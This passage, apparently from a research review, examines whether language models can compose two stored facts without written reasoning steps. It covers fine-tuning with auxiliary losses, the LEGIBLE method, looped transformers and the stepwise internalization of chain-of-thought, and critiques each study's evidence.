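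Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}$ is the usual loss and c sets the weight of $\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$, the extra term. They tried two versions of this term. One applies the logit lens to the representation and penalises the model unless the bridge is the most likely word. The other, which they call the embed lens, rewards similarity between the representation and the network's input vector for the bridge's name. They chose names that are a single token in Llama 3, so each bridge has one such vector.

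Neither version improved direct answers. The extra loss fell to zero during training, so the network learned to represent the bridge for the 450 people in the two-hop examples, but it didn't learn to do this for new people. On the test questions, the logit-lens loss was around 10 or worse, meaning the right spouse had a probability of about 1 in 22,000 or less.

The network never represented the right bridge on the test questions, so this failure is weak evidence about whether a network that does represent the bridge can use it. Another limitation, which Balesni and colleagues point out, is that their extra loss rewards finding the bridge but not using it for a second lookup.

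### Facts that appear together

Llama 3 8B did answer some questions directly when both facts had appeared in one training document, as in "Russ is married to Hay. Hay was born in Showing." It did about as well when the document also included irrelevant details about the couple, such as their heights and their love of climbing. Accuracy dropped when facts about three other triplets separated the two facts, and fell to chance with ten other triplets. Even then, the test loss was lower than for random answers.

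Balesni and colleagues count this as latent composition, but a shortcut could explain it equally well. They acknowledge that training on such documents makes "Russ" directly predictive of "Showing", in which case the model doesn't need Hay. With three other triplets, the document contains four cities. A model that only remembered which cities appeared alongside Russ could guess among them and be right a quarter of the time, or more often if the other triplets changed from document to document. In one informal rerun with a different random seed, accuracy in this condition was about 25%, compared with about 5% in the paper. That is a large difference for a change of seed, but 25% is no better than picking one of the four cities at random. A comparison with wrong answers from the same document would help to settle whether the model is combining facts or using the shortcut.

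Llama 3 8B also had some success without fine-tuning when the prompt contained the two facts mixed with those of ten other triplets. But the base models that Allen-Zhu trained had weak results even with the facts in the prompt.

### One invented fact and one real fact

The most convincing positive result comes from questions that combine an invented fact with a real one. For example, the model is trained on the fact that the fictional Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala. It is then asked who created her favourite language, which requires combining that fact with one from pretraining, that Martin Odersky created Scala. Balesni and colleagues based this test on an earlier experiment by Jiahai Feng and colleagues, which covered only one type of entity.

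They made 17 datasets of around 20 invented facts each, such as favourite languages and countries of birth, and fine-tuned Llama 3 8B separately on each one. The training data contained no two-hop questions, with or without written steps.

| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Invented fact alone | over 99% |
| Real fact alone | about 65% |
| Both combined, direct answer | about 20% |

The model knew only about 65% of the real facts. When it knew both the real fact and the invented one, it combined them roughly 30% of the time, a compositionality gap of around 70%. The gap was nearly 100% when both facts were invented. Results varied a lot between types of entity.

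Balesni and colleagues say that no shortcut could produce this result. That may be slightly too strong. One of their examples gives Finland as Nadia Virtanen's country of birth, and Virtanen is a common Finnish surname, so a model could guess the capital of her country from her name. But a surname gives no clue to a favourite programming language, so this can hardly explain the whole result.

Llama 3 8B Instruct must have had the ability to combine the facts before the fine-tuning, because the fine-tuning never required it. Meta had both pretrained and post-trained the model, and the experiment can't show which produced the ability.

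It also covers only one order, with the invented fact first and the real one second. The paper's summary, that models can combine two facts as long as one comes from pretraining, is broader than this. It would be useful to know whether a model can also go from a real fact, such as who created Scala, to an invented one about that person.

### A failure that may come from the setup

The first version of the paper did not include this experiment and reached a very different conclusion. In *The Two-Hop Curse*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) suggested that latent reasoning might be fundamentally limited in current language models, a limitation they thought might make models easier to oversee. They also reported that Llama 3.1 405B scored 0% on about half the categories of real two-hop questions when it answered directly.

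In the revised version, which has a new title, Balesni and colleagues warn against that reading. They say a result like their own zero may be a "spurious failure", in which a model fails because the experiment is artificial, not because it lacks the ability. The opposite mistake is a spurious success, in which a shortcut looks like reasoning. Greenblatt designed the dataset in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* to avoid both.

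Balesni and colleagues give one reason to doubt that fine-tuning stores facts differently from pretraining. Models that learn "A is B" often can't answer the reverse question about B, and other researchers have found this whether the models learned the fact in pretraining or in fine-tuning. So the two ways of learning can't be completely different. A difference in storage also wouldn't explain why models can combine an invented fact with a real one. Balesni and colleagues found that surprising and leave it open. Preliminary checks suggested that the learning rate, the number of passes through the data and the use of paraphrases were not the reason.

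A better explanation may be that the model had learned very little about each bridge. It had seen Hay in exactly two facts, and for the test triplets it had never seen a question that used Hay as an intermediate step. Scala, by contrast, appears in a great many documents, in many different roles. Results from small models trained from scratch also support this explanation. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that such models always failed when the second fact had appeared in training only by itself. *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* also presents evidence that a transformer has to learn each fact twice to answer directly, but not to answer with written steps.

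If this is right, the zero in the main experiment reflects the way the models learned these facts. It doesn't show that training on written steps would fail to help with facts from pretraining, which a model can already combine to some extent. To find out whether it would help, researchers could use the mixed questions about people like Nadia, training the model on written steps for some of the invented people and testing its direct answers about the others. Accuracy on these questions starts at about 20%, so it could either rise or fall.

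### A 2026 replication with a different remedy

In *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, Shi (2026) repeated the test that combines invented and real facts, using 18 sets of 20 invented facts and 1,380 two-hop questions. Plain fine-tuning gave 17% for Llama 3 8B, close to the original result, and 11% for Qwen2.5-7B. Shi also retested both versions of the extra loss from the earlier paper and added a new one, called LEGIBLE.

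LEGIBLE also trains the representation of the bridge, but towards a different target. Suppose the model is learning that Nadia's favourite language is Scala. Before training, Shi gives the model the sentence "This is about Scala" and records its hidden representation at the last word, $e_t$, at a chosen layer t. During training, the model reads a phrase such as "the favourite language of Nadia", and the extra loss measures how far its representation at the end of that phrase, $h_t$, is from the recorded one:

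$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{read}} = \frac{\lVert h_t - e_t \rVert^2}{\lVert e_t \rVert^2}$$

The model's internal representation of the phrase therefore becomes similar to the one it has just after reading the word "Scala". A further term keeps the representations for other people unchanged. The training includes no two-hop questions.

| | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 17% | 11% |
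| Embed lens | 17% | 11% |
| Logit lens | 22% | 20% |
| LEGIBLE | 49% | 41% |
| Real fact alone | 67% | 66% |

The last row gives the expected upper limit for any method. Llama 3 8B reaches about three-quarters of that limit with LEGIBLE and one quarter with plain fine-tuning.

Other experiments by Shi suggest why. They use a benchmark that changes one fact about a real person, such as their citizenship, and then asks for something that depends on it, such as their country's head of state. After plain fine-tuning, the model could state the new citizenship, but its representation of "the country she is a citizen of" was no closer to the new country than before. Replacing that representation with one recorded while the original model read the new country's name made the second lookup succeed more often, raising Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on a fill-in-the-blank version from between 21% and 28% to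 about 55%.

Shi found good evidence for the speculation by Balesni and colleagues that a vector suited to producing a name is poorly suited to looking up the next fact. Shi changed only the target in LEGIBLE. When the target was the vector that makes the model output the new country's name, 22% to 23% of answers were right across three models, compared with 62% to 71% with the usual target.

Shi used the same benchmark to compare plain fine-tuning with CaKE, an earlier method in which another language model writes practice questions that require reasoning with the changed fact. On 213 questions where the changed fact comes first, CaKE scored 27% to 34% across the three models, and plain fine-tuning scored 30% on all three. The practice questions did not measurably improve the models' ability to use the new fact directly. Balesni and colleagues found a similar result when they removed the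 written steps, but the models in Shi's comparison started well above zero, so a moderate improvement would have been visible.

Shi's scoring is too lenient for a test of direct answers. It counts a reply as right if the expected name appears anywhere in the first ten tokens, so a model can name the country first. Under a stricter rule that rejects any reply containing the bridge or the old answer, LEGIBLE scored 45% to 53%, and the best of the earlier methods scored 18% to 27%, depending on the model. These scores are much lower than under the original rule, but the ranking is the same.

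Questions where the changed fact comes second look easier, with plain fine-tuning already getting 81% to 89% of them right. But Shi trains a separate copy of the model for each case, and the right answer to these questions is the new name that copy has just practised. The copy could score well by repeating that name whenever a question seems related, so the result doesn't show whether models can combine a real first fact with a newly learned second one.

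LEGIBLE also worked on facts that Qwen2.5-7B had already learned in pretraining. Shi took two-hop questions for which the model could state both facts, then trained it again on only the first fact of each. Direct accuracy rose from 75% to 89% with LEGIBLE and fell to 57% with plain fine-tuning on the same text. Fine-tuning can evidently improve or damage latent composition of natural facts without adding new ones. Shi didn't test facts about wholly invented bridge entities such as Hay, for which the original model has no useful representation to copy because it has learned nothing about them before the training starts.

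## Pretraining with the intermediate fact stated or left out

In the experiments on invented facts, the models learned those facts in fine-tuning. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) put invented facts into pretraining instead. They trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, and for half of them they added statements that combine two facts. When every added statement named the bridge entity, the models got 2% of direct two-hop questions right, no better than chance.

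Each biography gives a person's birthday, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work, and names one friend and one enemy. For example, Marcus Halloway's friend is Delia Crane, who was born in Ashford. An added statement can take either of two forms:

- "Marcus Halloway's friend Delia Crane was born in Ashford."
- "Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford."

The version with Delia's name resembles a written reasoning step. Karmim and colleagues also wrote both versions as structured triples, which list only a person, a relation and a value.

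Their main model uses the GPT-2 small architecture, with 12 layers and 124 million parameters. The added statements made up 70% of its training text and the biographies the other 30%. They then fine-tuned the model on direct questions about three-quarters of the people in the exposed half, and tested it on the remaining quarter and on the held-out half of the population. Friends and enemies always belong to the same half, so a held-out person never appears in a two-hop statement.

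### Accuracy for each format

The table shows how often the models correctly answered two-hop questions about exposed people left out of the two-hop fine-tuning. The right-hand column comes from a repeat of the experiment with a Llama-style model of the same size.

| Added statements | GPT-2 | Llama-style |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 2% |
| Prose, bridge named | 2% | 2% |
| Triples, bridge named | 2% | 2% |
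| Prose, bridge left out | 54% | 69% |
| Triples, bridge left out | 71% | 77% |
| Prose, both versions | 68% | 58% |
| Triples, both versions | 69% | 74% |
| Prose and triples, both versions | 76% | 78% |

Statements that name Delia don't require the model to combine the two facts silently. When it predicts "Ashford", her name is already in the context, so it can recall her birth city from her biography. The same is true of trace distillation, because the model always predicts the next step with the earlier steps in its context.

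Karmim and colleagues conclude that naming the bridge becomes useful when the training text also contains statements without it, but the evidence is mixed. When the prose included both versions, the GPT-2 model rose from 54% to 68%, but the Llama-style model fell from 69% to 58%. With triples, both models lost two or three points. The best result came from prose and triples together, but no run combined them while always leaving the bridge out, so the variety of formats may explain the small lead.

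After pretraining on named bridges, the models scored 2% even on the questions that Karmim and colleagues had used to fine-tune them. The LoRA fine-tuning evidently couldn't teach these models 600,000 new answers, so the experiment doesn't show a model that learned to answer directly about some people and then failed with others. The pretraining text clearly made a difference, though, since the same kind of fine-tuning brought the GPT-2 model trained on triples without the bridge to 97% on those questions.

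### The added statements contain the answers

The high scores are much weaker evidence of composition than they seem, because the model may have seen the answers in pretraining. A pretraining statement such as "Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford" directly answers the question of where Marcus's friend was born. Karmim and colleagues kept the people in the test questions out of the two-hop fine-tuning, but they don't describe removing the tested facts from the pretraining statements.

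There are 800,000 two-hop facts about the exposed half. The prose version without the bridge added about 70 million tokens of distinct text, or 87 tokens per fact, which is enough to state every fact several times. The model trained on this text roughly 400 times. It could easily have memorised the birth city of Marcus's friend as a single fact, then learned from the fine-tuning to give it as an answer.

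In its best condition, the GPT-2 model correctly answered 76% of two-hop questions but named the right friend or enemy for only 60% of people. It might identify a friend internally without being able to produce the full name, but memorised answers are a simpler explanation here too.

The model's compositionality gap was 40%, so it got only 60% of questions right when it knew both facts. If both figures cover the same questions, the model must have done better when it did not know one of the facts, which makes little sense if it was combining them. These figures may be unreliable, because the paper also reports an overall single-fact accuracy of 99% for this condition, which can't be right if accuracy on friends and enemies is 60%.

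Accuracy on three-hop questions stayed at about 1%, even for exposed people. A model that had learned a general way to follow one fact to the next should have answered at least a few of them correctly. Karmim and colleagues suggest that the added text creates associations for particular people rather than a procedure the model can reuse.

The results for held-out people support that view. Two-hop accuracy for them never rose above 2% in any format. In some GPT-2 runs this was partly because the model had forgotten their biographies, since the added statements took up so much of the training. But the Llama-style model trained on triples without the bridge still answered 99% of single-fact questions about these people correctly, and only 1% of two-hop questions.

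The experiment is therefore decent evidence that text with the bridge written out doesn't by itself teach a small model to answer directly, but it is no evidence that leaving the bridge out teaches composition. Karmim and colleagues tried only one mixing ratio for each format and didn't test reinforcement learning or distillation. They used larger models, with up to 774 million parameters, only in a comparison without added statements. They expect scale to make no difference, partly because of the GPT-3 result, which is out of date. They never let a model write the friend's name before answering, so we can't tell how much the named bridges improved written reasoning.

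### What the second fact needs

A better test of composition keeps the tested combinations out of the training data. Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, did this with an artificial world of 2,000 entities and 200 relations, each represented by one meaningless token. They trained an 8-layer model from scratch on 40,000 single facts and on 273,600 two-hop questions with direct answers. These questions used 95% of the facts. The model saw the other 5%, the isolated facts, only by themselves.

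The model learned in three stages. It first memorised the training data. After much more training, it began to answer new questions that combined two facts from the 95%. Later still, it could answer questions whose first fact was isolated and whose second came from the 95%, but it never learned to answer questions whose second fact was isolated.

This shows that a transformer can learn latent composition from direct answers alone, since the model had never seen the answers to the test questions. But it learns to use a fact as the second hop only if some training questions use the fact that way. Ye and colleagues confirmed this by removing every training question that used certain facts as the second hop. The model then failed on test questions that needed those facts second, even though it had seen them by themselves and as the first hop of other questions. Its performance on other test questions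 didn't change. Facts that appeared more often as a second hop became usable earlier in training.

The first fact is easier because of the token order. A two-hop question in this world lists the starting entity, then the first relation, then the second. A question about the first fact alone consists of the same entity and first relation, so the network computes the same thing for both up to that point. Training on a single fact therefore also trains the first half of any two-hop question that begins with it. This advantage may be smaller in English, where a phrase like "the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*" puts the second relation first.

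Ye and colleagues also found that being able to read the bridge from a model's hidden states is weak evidence that the model can use it. With the logit lens, they could read the bridge from the middle of the network in 92% of cases even when the model had only memorised its training data and couldn't yet answer new questions. As the model improved, its representations of the same bridge in different questions became more similar. This similarity seems necessary but not sufficient, because the model also has to learn what to do with the bridge.

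These results explain why models failed on held-out people in the study by Karmim and colleagues, because those people's facts had never appeared as a second hop. They also predict that models could answer a question that starts with a held-out person if the friend came from the exposed half. Karmim and colleagues couldn't test this because no friendship crosses between the halves. The fine-tuning results in the previous section also fit this explanation, since the real facts that models could use as the second hop may well have been second hops in pretraining.

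The same stages appeared when Ye and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on this data, although its performance on questions that start with an isolated fact fluctuated a lot. When isolated facts made up half of all facts or more, the model never learned to use them, even as the first hop. Ye and colleagues warn that large language models have much richer knowledge and may combine it differently.

### More hops need more examples and more layers

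In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) studied how much training a model needs to answer directly as the number of hops grows. They trained GPT-2 models on short profiles of invented people, with facts such as "Jennifer's instructor is Robert", and on direct questions about chains of these facts. They tested the models on chains that weren't in the training questions.

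The table shows the smallest number of training questions, among those tried, that gave at least 80% accuracy. Only one number was tried for two-hop questions.

| | Two hops | Three hops | Four hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 people, 10 relations | 4,000 | 20,000 | 80,000 |
| 500 people, 20 relations | 20,000 | 200,000 | 2,000,000 |

In the larger world, each extra hop required ten times as many questions. Accuracy also rose abruptly, from 6% with one million four-hop questions to 100% with two million.

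The number of possible relation chains seems to be the main cause. With 20 relations, there are 400 possible two-hop chains from each person, 8,000 three-hop chains and 160,000 four-hop chains. When Yao, Du and colleagues allowed only one relation in each of the first two positions of a four-hop question, 20,000 training questions were enough again.

They describe the growth as exponential, which fits the figures, though these cover only three chain lengths and a coarse set of training sizes. But the share of all possible questions that the model needed fell from 50% for two hops to 25% for three and 12.5% for four, so the models did generalise to many chains they hadn't practised. In the larger world, a GPT-2 model with ordinary pretraining needed as many questions as an untrained one, and bigger GPT-2 models showed the same growth in the smaller world.

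The required number of layers grew more slowly. In the smaller world, a model needed three layers to get more than 90% of two-hop questions right, four layers for three-hop questions and five for four-hop questions. Yao, Du and colleagues also changed the internal representations of a 12-layer model to see which layers its answers depended on. The model followed the chain upwards through its layers, with the first bridge mattering most in the first layer, the second in the next two layers, and later bridges in higher layers.

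They also prove that the number of layers must grow at least in proportion to the number of hops. For k hops, a model with L layers must satisfy

$$L \ge \frac{k}{8pdH}$$

where p is the number of bits in each stored value, d is the width of the hidden representation and H is the number of attention heads. The proof assumes that the starting person doesn't affect what the model attends to, and it covers the hardest possible set of relations. For GPT-2 small with 16-bit values, the denominator is about 1.2 million, so the formula doesn't call for even a second layer until a question has more than a million hops. The evidence that real models need about one more layer per hop therefore comes from the experiment, not from the proof.

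The order of training made a large difference. When Yao, Du and colleagues began with two-hop questions, then added three-hop and finally four-hop ones, the model needed only 100,000 four-hop questions in the larger world instead of two million, along with 132,000 shorter questions. Mixing the same questions together from the start helped much less. All of these questions had direct answers, unlike in curricula that begin with written steps and gradually delete them. The benefit came from practising shorter chains without written steps. The model still needed more examples for three-hop and four-hop questions than for two-hop ones.

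### Lookups that the upper layers never learn

Zhang and colleagues used almost the same artificial world as Ye and colleagues to find out why an isolated fact fails as a second hop. In their 8-layer model, the bridge is ready at around layer 5, so the second lookup has to happen in layers 6 to 8. But when the model learns a single fact, the lower layers look it up and the upper layers only pass the answer to the output, so the upper layers never learn to look up that fact themselves.

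To test this, they blocked attention in layers 6 to 8. For single facts, stopping the relation from attending to the entity barely changed accuracy. For two-hop questions, stopping the second relation from attending to the position that holds the bridge reduced accuracy almost to zero. This explains how training produces the layer-order problem.

They then gave layers 6 to 8 extra training on the isolated facts. These layers received the hidden representations that normally reach them in a two-hop question, rather than the names of an entity and a relation. Direct answers improved substantially on two-hop questions whose second step used an isolated fact, even though the extra training contained no new two-hop questions.

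Their other remedy was a looped transformer that runs four layers twice, so the layers that learn a fact also do the second lookup. The table shows accuracy on new two-hop questions. "Practised" facts had appeared in two-hop training questions. The Wikidata column comes from a looped model trained on real facts written in ordinary language.

| First fact, second fact | Ordinary | Looped | Looped, Wikidata |
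|---|---|---|---|
| Practised, practised | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Isolated, practised | over 80% | 97% | 98% |
| Practised, isolated | about 0% | 97% | 79% |
| Isolated, isolated | about 0% | 84% | 66% |

A Llama-style looped model scored lower on pairs of isolated facts in the artificial world, at 54%, and about the same on Wikidata, at 62%. An appendix gives about 60% for the GPT-style looped model on these pairs, so the 84% may come from a version with more layers. Deeper looped models did better in the paper's tests, and one with only four layers scored about 10%.

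Looping seems to work by making the bridge look like ordinary input. Zhang and colleagues compared the network's representation of the bridge after layer 5 with the one it forms after layer 1 when it reads the bridge's name. The cosine similarity between the two, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction, was about 0 in the ordinary model and 0.81 in the looped one. Shi's fine-tuning method is meant to produce a similar match in a model that isn't looped.

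Zhang and Chen's looped models did far worse when trained to predict every token, but their test was harder because it used bridges that the models had not seen in two-hop questions. Zhang and colleagues used a world in which each entity has 20 facts, of which on average only one is isolated. Their model was therefore trained extensively on two-hop questions through nearly every bridge and only had to use one more fact about it, and a looped model may well need that training.

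### The near-perfect score comes from written steps

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that training on explicit chains of thought does better than looping, with nearly 100% accuracy even when both facts are isolated. They take that figure from *Compositional Generalization from Learned Skills via CoT Training* (Yao, Ren and colleagues, 2025), which used the same kind of artificial world and an 8-layer model.

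The first token the model generates is the bridge, so none of its answers is a no-CoT answer, and that score is not evidence that training on written steps improves direct answers. Yao, Ren and colleagues trained the model to produce the bridge after reading the question, and then to produce the answer after reading both the question and the bridge it had just written. The model does the same when tested. A formula for the test loss in their paper seems to skip the bridge, but their analysis of the network shows that the answer comes from a second forward pass that takes the written bridge as input.

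The 100% for explicit training and the 84% for looping therefore measure different abilities. An ordinary model scores about zero on pairs of isolated facts without written reasoning, and Yao, Ren and colleagues found no improvement even after millions of training steps. With written reasoning, their model learned to answer new questions about practised facts almost perfectly within about 4,000 training steps.

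They explain the difference with a standard rule of probability. If X is the question, C the bridge and Y the answer, then

$$P(Y \mid X) = \sum_{C} P(C \mid X)\,P(Y \mid X, C)$$

Training on written steps teaches the two factors on the right separately. The model learns to find the bridge from the question, and to find the answer once it has the bridge. Isolated facts cause no trouble because each step requires looking up only one fact. A model that answers directly has to compute the left side in one pass, which this training never requires.

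Training with written steps also takes fewer examples. Zhang and colleagues cite a finding by Boshi Wang and colleagues that direct answers to new questions emerge only when the training data has more than about 5.4 two-hop questions per single fact. A common dataset built from Wikipedia has about 0.5 per fact. Yao, Ren and colleagues trained with written steps at ratios from 0.001 to 12.6 and found that smaller ratios often led to faster progress on isolated facts, although very small ones could harm learning.

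Two of their other results give little support for a transfer to direct answers. In the model trained with written steps, the bridge of a question about practised facts was available at layer 3, compared with layer 5 in the model trained without written steps. They suggest that this leaves more layers for the second lookup. But they had trained the model to output the bridge at that point, so its early appearance isn't surprising, and the second lookup took place in a new forward pass anyway. For isolated facts, the bridge appeared no earlier than layer 5.

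In the other test, they ran the trained model's layers twice and put a placeholder where the bridge would normally go. They report that the correct answer could still be read at that position. This is much closer to a direct answer, and it suggests that a model might silently use what it learned from written steps if it could pass through its layers again. But they give no accuracy figure and no comparison with a model trained without written steps. The test also doubles the number of layers the model uses, so it provides little evidence about an ordinary forward pass.

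Zhang and colleagues' findings give a reason to expect little transfer in an ordinary transformer. When the bridge is written out, the lower layers can do the second lookup, as they do for a single fact, so the upper layers are still not trained to look up the fact from an internal representation of the bridge. An experiment could check this by training a model on direct answers for most facts and on written steps for the isolated ones, then asking for direct answers that need an isolated fact for the second lookup. If the model succeeded, using a fact in a written chain would be enough to make it available for latent composition. None of these studies includes that test.

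## Removing the written steps gradually during training

A model trained on written steps learns to find the bridge entity and use it, but always writes it down before answering. Internalization is meant to remove the need to write it down. This works extremely well for multiplication, but the evidence for two-hop questions about stored facts is limited and mixed. In one comparison, internalization raised accuracy without written steps by 4 points on one dataset and lowered it by 5 on another.

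### Imitating a teacher's hidden states

The earliest of these methods copies the hidden representations of a model that writes out its steps. In *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation*, Deng, Prasad and colleagues (2023) trained a teacher model to write out its reasoning and recorded its hidden representations as it wrote. This produced a grid with one vector for every layer and step token. They kept one vector per layer, along the diagonal from the first step token in the lowest layer to the last in the highest.

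Deng and colleagues then trained a student model to answer from these vectors and a third model, the emulator, to predict the vectors from the question alone. Finally, they joined the emulator to the student and trained the pair to give correct answers.

With this method, GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers, multiplied two five-digit numbers correctly 96% of the time without writing any steps, compared with 2% after training on answers alone. GPT-2 Small, with 12 layers, reached only 10%. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-2 Medium improved only from 17% to 22%, compared with 44% with written steps.

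The two networks don't necessarily follow the teacher's reasoning. Before the final joint training, Deng and colleagues could translate the emulator's predictions for GSM8K back into words that resembled the teacher's steps, but answer accuracy was only 9%. Joint training raised it to 22%, but the translated words then no longer made sense. The method also runs the two networks one after the other, so it has more layers than a single GPT-2.

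### Deleting the steps a few tokens at a time

Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, introduced stepwise internalization, which is simpler and needs only one model. Their example is 12 × 34. They write every number with its lowest digit first, so the steps 48 and 360 become "8 4" and "0 6 3", and the answer, 408, becomes "8 0 4". The training text changes as follows:

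| Stage | Question | Written steps | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 1 × 4 3 | 8 4 + 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| Three tokens deleted | 2 1 × 4 3 | 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| All tokens deleted | 2 1 × 4 3 | – | 8 0 4 |

In the middle row, the model still writes 360, but it has to add the 48 without having written it.

Training begins with the full steps, and the deletions then start from the left. If x is the question, $z_1, \dots, z_m$ are the step tokens and y is the answer, the loss at training step t is

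$$-\log P_\theta(y, z_{s(t)+1}, \dots, z_m \mid x), \qquad s(t) = \left\lfloor \Delta\,\frac{t}{T} \right\rfloor$$

Here T is the number of training steps in one pass through the data, and Δ is the number of tokens deleted per pass, which Deng and colleagues set to 8. The reasoning for a nine-digit multiplication is 246 tokens long, so deleting all of it takes 31 passes. Once s(t) reaches m, the loss covers only the answer.

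The loss jumps after each deletion because the model has never trained without that token. To reduce the jump, Deng and colleagues delete a random number of extra tokens, o, with probability proportional to $e^{-\lambda o}$. With λ = 4, o is zero about 98% of the time, and in the remaining cases the model trains with at least the next token already missing. They also reset the optimizer, the algorithm that updates the weights, after every deletion, because its running averages of past gradients no longer suit the changed loss.

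The method is sensitive to training settings and the random seed. On seven-digit problems, accuracy dropped to zero partway through training and then recovered. When Deng and colleagues left out the random offset or the resets, or deleted 16 tokens per pass, accuracy did not fully recover. Deleting from the right also worked much worse. They suspect that this forces the model to do the missing work in the few positions just before the answer, whereas deleting from the left lets it spread the early steps across the whole question. Even with the standard eight tokens per pass, one of two runs on nine-digit problems failed, though they differed only in their random seed.

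The successful runs were impressive, however. These are the results for GPT-2 Small, by the number of digits in each factor:

| | 4 digits | 5 digits | 7 digits | 9 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 29% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Imitating hidden states | 97% | 10% | – | – |
| Stepwise internalization | 100% | 95% | 95% | 99% |
| Full written steps | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The models in the first and third rows both answer directly, start from the same pretrained network and train on the same kind of problems, so the difference between them must come mostly from the written steps and their gradual removal. This is very good evidence that training on written steps can improve direct answers, at least in arithmetic. But on eleven-digit problems, GPT-2 Small could not internalize all the steps, though it got more than 70% right when it still wrote some of them.

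On GSM8K, the benefit varied a lot between models:

| | Answers only | Stepwise internalization | Full written steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 13% | 30% | 41% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 17% | 35% | 44% |
| Phi-3 3.8B | 28% | 31% | 74% |
| Mistral 7B | 38% | 51% | 68% |

Phi-3 gained only 3 points, which could be due to chance on a test of 1,300 problems. It had by far the most room to improve, since writing out the steps raised its score by 46 points. Deng and colleagues don't explain this result.

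### How a small network does without the steps

In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) used stepwise internalization to train a two-layer network to multiply four-digit numbers, then examined how it did so. The network got every problem right, while the same network trained on answers alone got fewer than 1% right. A 12-layer network trained on answers alone did no better.

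The hundreds digit of a product depends on three products of digit pairs, plus a carry. In the first layer of the internalized network, each attention head at a given token position picks out one pair of digits, and the network stores their product at that position. The second layer collects the relevant products from those positions. The written reasoning for a four-digit problem takes 46 tokens, but two layers are enough because the network can calculate the digit products in parallel.

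Multiplication has another advantage over two-hop questions. The answer has up to eight digits, and the network writes the lowest one first, so each digit comes from a new forward pass that can use the digits already written. Bai and colleagues found that the network also stores some digit products at the positions of earlier answer digits. Neither would help a model answer "Yoko Ono", because it has to identify Lennon before it writes the first token.

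Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning through Internalization*, chose tasks that look more sequential. In one, the network starts with a number from 0 to 6 and adds another such number up to 25 times, keeping only the remainder after division by 7 each time. Four-layer networks trained on final answers alone failed, but those trained to write every remainder succeeded and, after stepwise internalization, often gave the final remainder directly. A single layer could be enough for some tasks of this kind.

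When Tsilivis and colleagues kept the number of weights roughly the same, wide networks also did better than deep ones. We would expect the opposite if the networks performed one step per layer, so they must have learned a more parallel method, perhaps adding all the numbers and then taking the remainder of the total.

A method like that can be less reliable than the steps it replaces. Twenty-five random numbers from 0 to 6 add up to 75 on average, and seldom to less than 45 or more than 105. A network that learned the remainders of common totals could easily fail on a rare one. Tsilivis and colleagues found that the internalized networks were much less accurate on inputs with unusual totals, and that accuracy on these inputs fell as they deleted more steps. Networks that wrote out every step lost little or no accuracy on them.

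Removing the steps gradually turned out to be unnecessary. Tsilivis and colleagues also trained a network on a random mixture of examples with all, some or none of the steps, each with a hint about the length of the answer. The network could then either answer directly or write out every step. This is useful because the standard procedure ends by training only on direct answers, which could damage the model's ability to reason in writing.

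Two mathematical proofs help explain why gradually removing the written steps can succeed where direct training fails. Tsilivis and colleagues, and Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) in *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought*, each proved that simplified transformers can learn parity this way. Parity is the task of determining whether a hidden subset of the input bits contains an odd number of ones. Learning which bits count from answers alone is very hard, because leaving out even one of them makes the others useless for predicting the answer. The written steps reveal the selected bits a few at a time, and once the network has found them, it no longer needs the steps.

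The network of Huang and colleagues combines the selected bits in pairs, then keeps combining the results in pairs, so 16 bits take only four layers. Huang and colleagues also keep blank positions in place of the removed steps, which provide the same kind of extra space as filler tokens.

### Stored facts are a different problem

In all of these tasks, the question contains every input, and the same procedure works for every question. A network that has learned to multiply can therefore multiply two numbers it has never seen. But a model that has learned to name the spouse of the performer of *Imagine* must retrieve two different facts for the next song, and it may have stored the second fact only in layers earlier than those where it retrieves the first.

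Shi's other results suggest that there is no general fix for this. LEGIBLE, Shi's method of rewriting facts, improved two-hop answers that use the rewritten facts. But after Shi rewrote 120 facts of one type in Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy on questions that needed other facts of that type rose only from 54% to 56%.

Shi also found that, in a question about where "the person who wrote" a certain book died, the model's representation of the author was very different from the one it forms when it reads the author's name. Replacing the first representation with the second raised accuracy from 27% to 39%. Shi then looked for a single conversion that would work for every author by fitting a linear map between the two representations on half of the authors. The map did not improve accuracy for the other half, which was 23% to 27%.

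Ye and colleagues found that a model needed practice with a fact in two-hop questions to use it as the second hop, but not to use it as the first. *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* reports that transformers needed such practice for the first hop too.

Adding a loss term for the intermediate result has also worked better for arithmetic than for facts. Bai and colleagues got their network to learn multiplication without written steps by adding a loss term that trains it to represent a running sum. Balesni and colleagues added a similar term for the bridge entity, but it worked only for the people in the training questions. A network can compute a running sum from the digits by a rule, but it can't work out from Russ's name that he is married to Hay.

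Having all the information in the prompt isn't enough, however. On artificial graphs, the models that Detkov and colleagues tested could name a neighbour of a given node 99% to 100% of the time, but a node two links away only 9% to 40% of the time. The models' accuracy on chains of facts in the prompt also fell after three hops. At six hops, Kimi scored 29% and the DeepSeek and Nemotron models were at chance. A model also needs a procedure for following links without writing out the steps, which internalization might be able to teach.

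### A comparison on two-hop questions

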